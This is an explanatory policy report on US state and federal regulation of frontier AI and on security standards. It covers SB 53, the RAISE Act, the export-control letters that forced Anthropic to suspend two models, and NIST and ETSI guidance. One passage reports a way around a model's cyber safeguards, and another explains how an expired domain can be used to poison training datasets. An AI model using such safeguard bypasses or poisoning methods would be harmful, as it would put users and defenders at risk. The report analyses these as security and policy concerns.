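Neither stage reaches the threshold alone, but their total passes it two-thirds of the way through the further training. In California and New York, a company also counts as a frontier developer if it "intends to use" that much computing power, so one that planned both stages would qualify from the first day. The Illinois definition omits those words. But even in California, the framework applies to "frontier models", which the law defines by the training they have already had, so on a literal reading it need not cover a copy of the weights saved after the first stage.

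The compute total is harder to apply when a company retrains someone else's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that firms which only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. The statutes do not expressly address whether a firm becomes one if it downloads an open-weight model just below the threshold and trains it past that threshold. They count modifications to "a preceding foundation model" without specifying who must have made that model.

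The heavier duties apply only to large frontier developers, meaning those whose combined revenue with their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

| Duty | Who has it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | All three states |
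| Report critical safety incidents | Every frontier developer | All three states |
| Publish a framework, including weight security, and comply with it | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | Large frontier developers | All three states |
| Send the state summaries of assessed risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | All three states |
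| File a statement of ownership and contacts | Large frontier developers | New York and Illinois |
| Hire an independent auditor every year | Large frontier developers | Illinois |

A smaller frontier developer therefore does not have to publish anything about how it protects its weights. Revenue is a poor guide to whether a model is worth stealing, since a start-up could spend billions of investors' dollars on training before it has many customers. California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it acknowledged that their models might pose significant risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

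### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. SB 53, enacted in 2025, sets no start date, so it took effect under the state's default rule on January 1, 2026.

| Law | Signed | In force | Framework required from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 19 December 2025 (amendment: 27 March 2026) | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
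| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the signing date for California's law, and the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives both signing dates for New York's.

The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 under section 99, but section 10(a) requires a framework only "Beginning January 1, 2028". Some summaries wrongly give 2027 as the start of the framework duty. The annual audits also start in 2028. Other duties have no later start date, so developers must publish basic facts about new models from 1 January 2027, and large developers must have filed their ownership statements by that date.

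Sources also disagree on the signing date, although no deadline depends on it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July. The Illinois State Association of Counties' *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026) gives 6 July, which fits a Daily Herald report that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on a Monday.

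Illinois's requirements start later, but this makes little difference to what a large developer has to write, because California already requires a framework. The delay mainly affects when Illinois can itself require a framework and have an auditor check it.

### Is disclosure enough?

The argument for flexibility behind the EU's Code applies to the state laws too. California also found that existing voluntary reports were inconsistent and insufficient, and that more transparency would improve accountability, competition and public trust. Published frameworks let customers, researchers and journalists compare companies, which is harder in the EU, where the detailed Model Report goes to the AI Office.

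The shared wording also reduces the cost of complying in several states. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. Pritzker made a similar case in Illinois, arguing that Congress and the president should pass such a law but had been unwilling to. Publishing a framework is compulsory, unlike signing the EU's Code, so Meta, which declined to sign, must still publish one in California if it trains a model above the threshold.

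This approach is weak because a developer can promise very little. The wording even gives developers a reason to be vague, since they might later break any specific commitment they make. A developer that finds a promise too expensive can also replace it if it publishes the change and a justification in time. The laws forbid large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but a developer that promises little can still describe its compliance truthfully.

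Developers may redact what they need to in order to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, so outsiders may not see the most useful details. Developers must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. Redaction is reasonable because a precise account of a company's defences would help a thief. But weight security is likely to be among the most heavily redacted parts of the framework, so it will be the hardest part for the public to compare across companies.

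Two provisions could limit the problem. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements, including a requirement to send frameworks to the office. Illinois gives auditors access to the unredacted documents, but the auditors check compliance with the law, which sets no minimum level of security.

Disclosure would work much better if developers promised to meet an outside standard. A company that wrote the EU's Appendix 4 or a particular RAND level into its framework would turn a voluntary measure into a commitment that California could enforce. None of the three laws requires this. They work well when a company does less than it promised, but poorly when the promise itself was too weak.

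### The federal threat to state laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 11 December 2025. It calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 different state regimes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one instructs federal agencies to pressure the states instead.

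The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that may violate the Constitution by compelling developers to disclose information. States with laws on the list would lose certain federal broadband money, and agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. After the list was published, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission would have 90 days to open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws.

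The Attorney General created the task force on 9 January 2026 (Department of Justice, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force*, 2026). The list was due on 11 March. In June the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported that the Commerce Department had still not published it and that only the Justice Department had met its deadline. Without the list, the broadband penalty could not apply to any state, and the deadline for the disclosure proceeding had not started to run.

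Nobody appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or the Illinois law. The order names only one state law, Colorado's, which concerns discrimination by algorithms. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against that law (Axios, *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026). Jenner & Block wrote that it was uncertain which laws might be next (*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). New York's is a plausible candidate because two members of Congress asked the Commerce Department in February to put the RAISE Act on its list, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence (2026).

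The three laws could be challenged on several grounds. The Institute for Law & AI expects the task force to rely partly on the "dormant commerce clause", a constitutional doctrine that limits how much states may burden interstate trade. Because the laws share a template, a developer can largely satisfy all three with one document, which weakens the complaint that state rules form a patchwork. The laws may be more vulnerable to arguments about compelled speech, because they work by requiring companies to publish information.

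xAI has already attacked another Californian disclosure law, which requires companies to reveal their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of that law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". SB 53 is less exposed to this objection because it lets developers redact trade secrets.

Congress could override the state laws more directly. A House draft would suspend state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). A Senate draft would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

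The states can also accept compliance with some federal rules in place of their own. California and New York can do so for incident reporting if the federal rule is equivalent. Illinois can do so for its whole Act, but only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least as strict as the Act's.

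## What has the US federal government done?

Congress has passed no law that requires AI developers to secure their models. Presidents and agencies have made federal policy through executive orders, export controls and private letters to individual companies. They have reversed direction twice since 2023. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off two models, ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI.

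### Rules made and unmade, 2023 to 2025

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry, to require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government who held the model weights and which physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. Developers also had to report how they protected the training run against sophisticated attackers. Like California's law today, the order required developers to describe their security but didn't require any particular level of it, but the descriptions went to the government rather than the public. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

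In its last week, the Biden administration had also published the AI Diffusion Rule, which for the first time required a licence to export model weights. The rule covered unpublished weights of models above the same 10^26 threshold. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*).

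The new administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was mainly about building AI faster. But it also recommended that defence, homeland security and intelligence agencies help leading developers protect their models from hackers and insiders, and it called for security standards for data centres that serve the military and the intelligence services. These were instructions to agencies, and at the end of 2025 no federal rule required developers to protect their model weights or even to describe how they did so.

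### Mythos Preview changes the politics

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave the model to a few dozen security vendors and technology companies and to the US government, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The model reportedly found weaknesses in widely used systems that human researchers had missed for decades.

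The Trump administration had campaigned against AI regulation, but it now had a reason to want to see new models early. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) lists Mythos as one motive for the June order and describes the dispute over its text. An earlier draft gave the government 90 days to review a model. Trump held that draft back because he worried it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, reportedly dropped his own opposition after the review period was cut to 30 days.

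Officials worried more about what such models could do to hospitals, banks and power companies than about theft of the models, and that priority shaped the order.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its third section, "Secure Frontier Model Deployment", gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up a system for reviewing new models. The Department of War was to act through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text in the Federal Register, gives the Commerce Department only a consultative role.

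Clause (a) orders a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber capabilities count, so a model that excelled at designing pathogens but hacked poorly would not qualify.

The EU and state laws base their thresholds on the number of computing operations used in training. This is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it before training starts. No developer can predict its model's score on tests it has never seen. The consultant De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has for decades published simple thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She proposes doing the same for AI.

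The Director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. The phrase could refer to setting the threshold, judging a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, which would leave nobody outside government with the expertise and the access to catch a mistake. The article suggests using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no firm right to see the results for its own model.

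Clause (b) requires the agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together.

Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* shows that the order's 30 days come before a model's release to the developer's partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. A developer that wants its partners to have a model on 1 March, for example, could give the government access from 30 January. The order does not determine when, or whether, the public gets the model. It also does not specify what happens if the tests are unfinished after 30 days, or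 if officials find a danger that the developer disputes. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, at the risk of legal and financial retaliation.

The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and non-disclosure. These protect the developer, since a model could leak through any official with access to it. The order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework.

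The order does not define "trusted partner". The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, and the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered models. Early access lets such organisations find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. It is also commercially valuable, and Just Security's analysis warns that a few leading firms will help write the rules on who receives it. By early August roughly 100 organisations had access to restricted models, according to De Mooy, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them.

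Under clause (c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause limits only what agencies can do under Section 3 and does not affect their powers under other laws, including export controls. The closing provisions state that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not sue over clause (c) alone.

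Section 3 does not cover security on the developer's own premises, so a company could take part in every step of the framework while keeping its weights on an unencrypted server. The order's opening section makes it national policy to protect American intellectual property from theft, but no task in Section 3 applies that policy to weights held by developers. The closest measure is a national security memorandum that Trump issued on 5 June. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI, for example through joint testing and technical support. The memorandum offers help, but neither it nor the June 2026 order restored the 2023 order's requirement that developers tell the government how they guarded their weights.

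### The export-control letters to Anthropic

The government did not wait for the framework before acting.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to invited customers |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department requires a licence for any foreign access to either model |
| 26 June | The department exempts approved users of Mythos 5; OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
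| 30 June | The department withdraws all the controls of 12 June |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |
| 1 August | Deadline for the voluntary framework |

Anthropic received the first letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, on 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, can use to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times, Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States.

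HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this affected hundreds of millions of people.

A reported way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks triggered the controls. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of how serious it was. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown that the flaw could make the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only after the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and exposed only minor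 software vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. It added that perfect safeguards are probably impossible at present, so applying the same standard to all developers would halt nearly all new releases.

Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and the letter gave no reasons. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he said that a different part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, carries out such evaluations. He also confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said that no such review was required.

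Even as the government described it, the problem was misuse by people with ordinary accounts, not theft. A ban on foreigners was poorly suited to that problem, because Americans can exploit a weak safeguard too. Rozenshtein notes that restricting foreign employees could also have kept away some of the researchers best able to fix the safeguard.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff and Anthropic's own foreign staff to use Mythos 5, but left the ban on Fable 5 in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the original concern.

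Four days later the department withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed to actively look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic also promised designated government partners wider early access to future models and began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common severity scale for safeguard flaws.

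Some European lawmakers called the US government's power over the models a "kill switch". The European Commission's Action Plan addressed the same worry a week after the controls ended.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-5.6, to everyone at once, but two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, asked it to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

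OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the company had known it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer and limit the number to about 20. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the strongest version did not reach the "Critical" level for cyber ability in the company's own safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI objected that this kind of government approval process kept good tools from everyone, including defenders, and should not become "the long-term default".

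The administration gave its approval on 7 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the public release followed two days later. In Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The partners-only stage lasted 13 days. OpenAI had been previewing the model with the government for about a month before that, so the whole process took longer than the order's 30 days. But the framework did not exist yet, and the order does not limit how long a partners-only stage may last.

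### The framework that the White House will not publish

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The press has reported some of the framework's contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* says that companies can voluntarily submit closed models, which the government then reviews under agreed security terms, and that the framework explicitly places no restrictions on open models after their release. The security terms presumably implement the order's promise of confidentiality and cybersecurity, but outsiders cannot tell how strict they are.

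Keeping the tests themselves secret makes sense, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities would interest attackers. Neither reason justifies secrecy about how long a review may last or how a company can contest the result. De Mooy argues that the government should also publish yearly figures on how many models it has reviewed and the outcomes. But days after the order, officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models.

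Keeping the framework secret also gives large companies an advantage. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported in September that the big developers had read the framework, while open-source developers had largely not been shown it. A coalition of groups from left and right was asking the White House to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was still unpublished on 13 October, and that outsiders could not tell which models it covers or whether participating developers may also share their models with foreign governments.

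### Does this amount to licensing?

Critics from both sides of American politics began calling the new arrangements a licensing system almost at once. On 26 June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, described the order as "de facto" involuntary preapproval and said the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed this.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written by Conner for the progressive Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for the claim in its title. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the government now influences which standards a model must meet, who receives it early and when the public gets it, and that every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a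 dangerous model. He objects to doing so in secret and without a statute, because that would let an administration favour companies it likes and punish those it doesn't. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had designated it a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop limits on the military use of its models.

The administration responds that the framework is voluntary. Clause (c) of the order supports this, but Kessler's testimony supports it less well. Kessler conceded much of the critics' argument when a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that developers who ignore the order's process have now learned that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" for restricting their models.

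An ordinary licensing system has features that are easy to look for.

| Feature of ordinary licensing | Federal practice since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law requires permission before release | No law or published rule does |
| Applicants can read the criteria | The benchmark is classified and the framework unpublished |
| A deadline has known consequences | The order allows up to 30 days, with no stated result when they end |
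| The applicant gets a reasoned decision and can appeal | The order provides for neither |
| Release without permission brings a penalty | None under the order, but the Commerce Department can impose export controls, which carry civil and criminal penalties |

By this test, the government has the power to stop a release without the procedure that normally comes with such a power. Anthropic's experience also shows that cooperating with the government does not protect a company from this power. Anthropic had worked with the government for weeks before launch to test Fable 5's safeguards. With a licence, it would at least have known that it could go ahead. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is fair and based on technical facts.

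The evidence that companies in general cooperate out of fear is weaker. Only one company has received a binding order, and that order lasted 18 days. OpenAI had begun showing GPT-5.6 to officials before Anthropic's letter arrived, and it described the limited preview as the quickest way to a full release. OpenAI may well have agreed to some delay without any threat.

The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part. The threat of export controls helps close those gaps, but it also makes the system less voluntary. Only Congress could resolve the administration's dilemma openly, and several pending bills would do so.

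### Is there legal authority for it?

The order cites no specific statute, so on its own it could not force a developer to submit a model. The legal force comes from the export-control letter of 12 June. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first is in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets the department require a licence for items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

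The second provision concerns particular countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented.

Export rules are harder to apply when a foreigner types a question into a company's model. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But a user of Fable 5 receives only its answers, not its weights or code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security treated remote use of software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which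 suggests that its members thought the department lacked the power to control it.

The department could argue that giving access to a model amounts to handing over the technology itself, because a rival can copy the model's abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing. The export rules do not treat handing over a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it to something like its source code. Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument, that some individual answers, such as working attack code, might themselves count as controlled technology. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch them, a factual point the two sides dispute.

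The department would have a stronger legal basis for controlling the weights. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export control, because they are the technology itself. The government could probably require a licence before a developer sends weights abroad or gives a foreign employee direct access to them. This would control who may lawfully receive the weights, but it would not make the developer's network harder for thieves to break into.

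Legion, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued over the letter on 23 June, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. A week later the department withdrew the controls, which may have left the court with nothing to block. No court appears to have ruled on whether the letter was lawful, so a developer that received a similar one would have to decide, perhaps within 90 minutes, whether to obey it or risk prosecution.

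## What do voluntary standards and official guidance ask for?

European and US laws contain little practical advice for engineers on securing a model, apart from the EU's Code of Practice. Most practical advice comes from cyber agencies and standards bodies, which publish guidelines, codes and catalogues of controls that few organisations have to follow. These publications are mainly for organisations that adapt or buy AI systems, so the advice often suits a bank with a fraud detector better than a company training a frontier model.

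### From the 2023 guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its American counterpart, CISA, published *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. The guidelines are written for "providers" of AI systems in general. Their four parts cover design, development, deployment, and operation and maintenance, with no separate part on retirement. They advise developers to compute digital fingerprints of model files and datasets as soon as training ends, so that anyone can detect a later change. They also advise releasing a model only after security tests such as red-teaming.

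The British government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published on 31 January 2025, is more specific. It has 13 principles, names who is responsible for each requirement, and treats the end of a system's life as a separate phase. The Code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, but compliance with both is voluntary.

Britain intended the Code to become an international standard. In April 2025 ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies, issued a technical specification with 13 principles. The principles break down into 72 items, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. ETSI followed the specification in December 2025 with a full European standard, EN 304 223, titled *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)*. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, the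 trade association techUK traces the standard to both the 2023 guidelines and the British Code.

### Who does what, from design to end of life

The standard assigns its requirements to three technical roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system, system operators run it within their own infrastructure, and data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. One organisation can have more than one role. For example, a financial firm that fine-tunes an open-source model to detect fraud is both a developer and a system operator, according to the trade publication AI News.

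Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* lists the standard's five phases. The British Code's principles correspond to these phases as follows.

| Phase | Main requirements | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Train staff, work out the likely attacks, keep humans able to oversee the system | Developers and system operators |
| Development | List and protect assets, separate the training environment, check suppliers, document data, test before release | Developers, with operators and data custodians |
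| Deployment | Explain to users how the system handles their data, and support them after an incident | System operators |
| Maintenance | Issue security updates, keep logs and look for unusual behaviour | Developers for updates, operators for monitoring |
| End of life | Dispose of models, data and settings securely | Developers and operators, with data custodians |

The Code acknowledges that a developer will probably discover poisoned public data only after training, if at all, so it requires the developer to document where the data came from. It also recommends recording the web address of each scraped page and the time of collection. If researchers later report that someone tampered with a website during a certain week, the developer can check whether its dataset contains pages from that week. These records don't prevent poisoning, but the Code goes further than the EU's Code of Practice,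 which only tells developers to look for signs of tampering.

The British Code is much weaker on theft. Where weights could be confidential, developers must put "proportionate" protections in place. The Code has no equivalent of the EU's register of copies or its 256-bit encryption, and developers need not state which attackers they plan to stop. A company could decide that measures against only amateurs were proportionate. The Code is a little more concrete about customers who query a model through an interface. It suggests limiting how fast they can send queries, which slows attempts to copy the model's abilities through distillation.

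In the maintenance phase, organisations must treat a major update as a significant change and reassess their security, according to the consultancy Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)*. At the end of life, they must securely dispose of or transfer models, datasets and configuration files. Batzolis and colleagues warn that otherwise old weights may reveal training data, forgotten access keys may still work, and an attacker may claim a retired model's name. Software that still downloads the model by name could then fetch the attacker's version.

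### NIST's unfinished set

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is writing several documents on AI security at different levels of detail. Some have new names because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. The Cyber AI Profile is now the Cyber SI Profile, although documents issued earlier keep their titles.

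NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework lists outcomes that a good security programme should achieve. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the framework to AI and divides the subject into "Secure", "Defend" and "Thwart". Only "Secure" is about protecting AI systems. "Defend" covers using AI for defence, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI.

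NIST (2026) gives each outcome a proposed priority of 1 (high), 2 (moderate) or 3 (foundational). Under "Secure", managing access permissions gets a 1 because AI systems can interact in unpredictable ways and may need their own policies. Controlling physical access gets a 3, with a note that standard practice applies. A 3 is sensible for an office that uses a chatbot, but a frontier developer protecting its model weights from foreign intelligence services would need to raise the priority, which the Profile allows.

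The Profile also adapts guidance on recovering from an attack to AI. Companies usually restore their software from a backup, but that doesn't fix a model that has learned something harmful. Megas and colleagues recommend keeping stable backups of the model and potentially earlier versions of the datasets.

NIST's control overlays are more specific. They start from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and refinements for all kinds of computer systems. An overlay selects the controls that matter in a given situation and adapts them to it. NIST plans overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, AI agents and AI developers.

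Developers can already use SP 800-218A, which extends NIST's general framework for secure software development to AI. NIST wrote it under President Biden's 2023 order, and it remained in place after the order was repealed. For example, it recommends that developers analyse data for signs of poisoning before they train or fine-tune a model on it. It also recommends protecting weights in proportion to the risk, with measures such as encryption, approval by more than one person and isolated environments.

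| NIST document | Purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Priorities for a security programme | Preliminary draft of December 2025; NIST is reviewing comments |
| Control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Specific controls for each type of AI use | Outline of one overlay, January 2026 |
| SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI | Final since July 2024 |
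| Attack taxonomy (SP 2400-102) | Common names for attacks and defences, with a focus on AI agents | Draft of 9 November 2026, open for comment until 18 December |
| AI Risk Management Framework | Managing AI risks of every kind | Version 1.0 is final; NIST released a draft successor on 9 December 2026 |

The Profile's status comes from NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, the taxonomy's dates from a NIST bulletin (2026), and the news of the successor framework from a NIST announcement (2026).

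The overlays are running late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January it moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, but the project page still listed no public draft when NIST updated it on 20 October. The volume for AI developers, which would matter most to frontier companies, is the fourth of five planned. NIST hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources.

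### How an ordinary control changes for a model

Least privilege, one of the oldest rules in computer security, gives each person or program only the access needed for its job. NIST's catalogue lists it as control AC-06. NIST's (2026) outline for predictive AI, meaning models that forecast or classify, shows how the control changes when it is used to protect a model.

NIST keeps the wording of the requirement and adds guidance on what it covers. The "users" now include training pipelines (the chains of programs that prepare data and train the model), the services that run the model, AI agents and monitoring tools. Organisations should consider giving each of these its own identity, and should restrict each account to particular datasets, model files and computers. The control applies throughout the model's life, and NIST expects the necessary permissions to change between stages.

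Suppose a bank retrains its fraud detector every night, using a program that shares an account with the live service and has access to everything. Under the overlay, the program could read the approved transactions and save a new model in a holding area, but couldn't replace the live model. A separate account would do that after testing. An attacker who hijacked the retraining program could still corrupt the next version, but would have to get it past the tests, and the logs would show which program made the change.

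The outline is less convincing on theft. The standard set of controls that NIST recommends for systems of moderate importance omits SC-07(10), which covers preventing data from leaving a system. The overlay adds it, but only for deployment and maintenance, on the assumption that the impact of such a leak "may be lower" during development and training. That is a poor assumption for a frontier developer, whose saved checkpoints are usable models before training finishes, though it may hold for a bank's fraud detector. NIST will need a different assumption in its volume for AI developers.

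### Guidance on training data

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI published *AI Data Security* with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers the risks of untrustworthy data suppliers, deliberate poisoning, and drift, which is a gradual change in the real world that makes a model less accurate.

The guidance explains how an attacker can poison a dataset without breaking into anything. Many large image collections are really lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the images for itself. An attacker can buy an expired domain name on the list and put different images at the old addresses, so later users download those instead of the harmless ones that were there when the list was compiled. If the people who compile the list publish a fingerprint of each original image, the developer's software can reject the replacements.

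The agencies also recommend encryption, secure deletion, access limits based on how sensitive the data is, and digital signatures for approved changes to a dataset. Most of these measures, like fingerprints, do little about material that was already poisoned when the dataset's compilers listed it.

### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to assess risks and impacts, control its data resources and releases, oversee suppliers, keep records, monitor results and correct problems, in a repeating cycle of planning, doing, checking and improving. An accredited auditor can then certify that the organisation meets the standard.

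The certificate covers the management system, and only for the parts of the company within its stated scope. An auditor can confirm that the company assessed the risk of theft and followed its own plan, but the standard doesn't specify how hard it must be to steal the weights. The American state laws also hold developers to plans they write themselves, but certification adds a check by an outside auditor.

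### A fraud model under two documents

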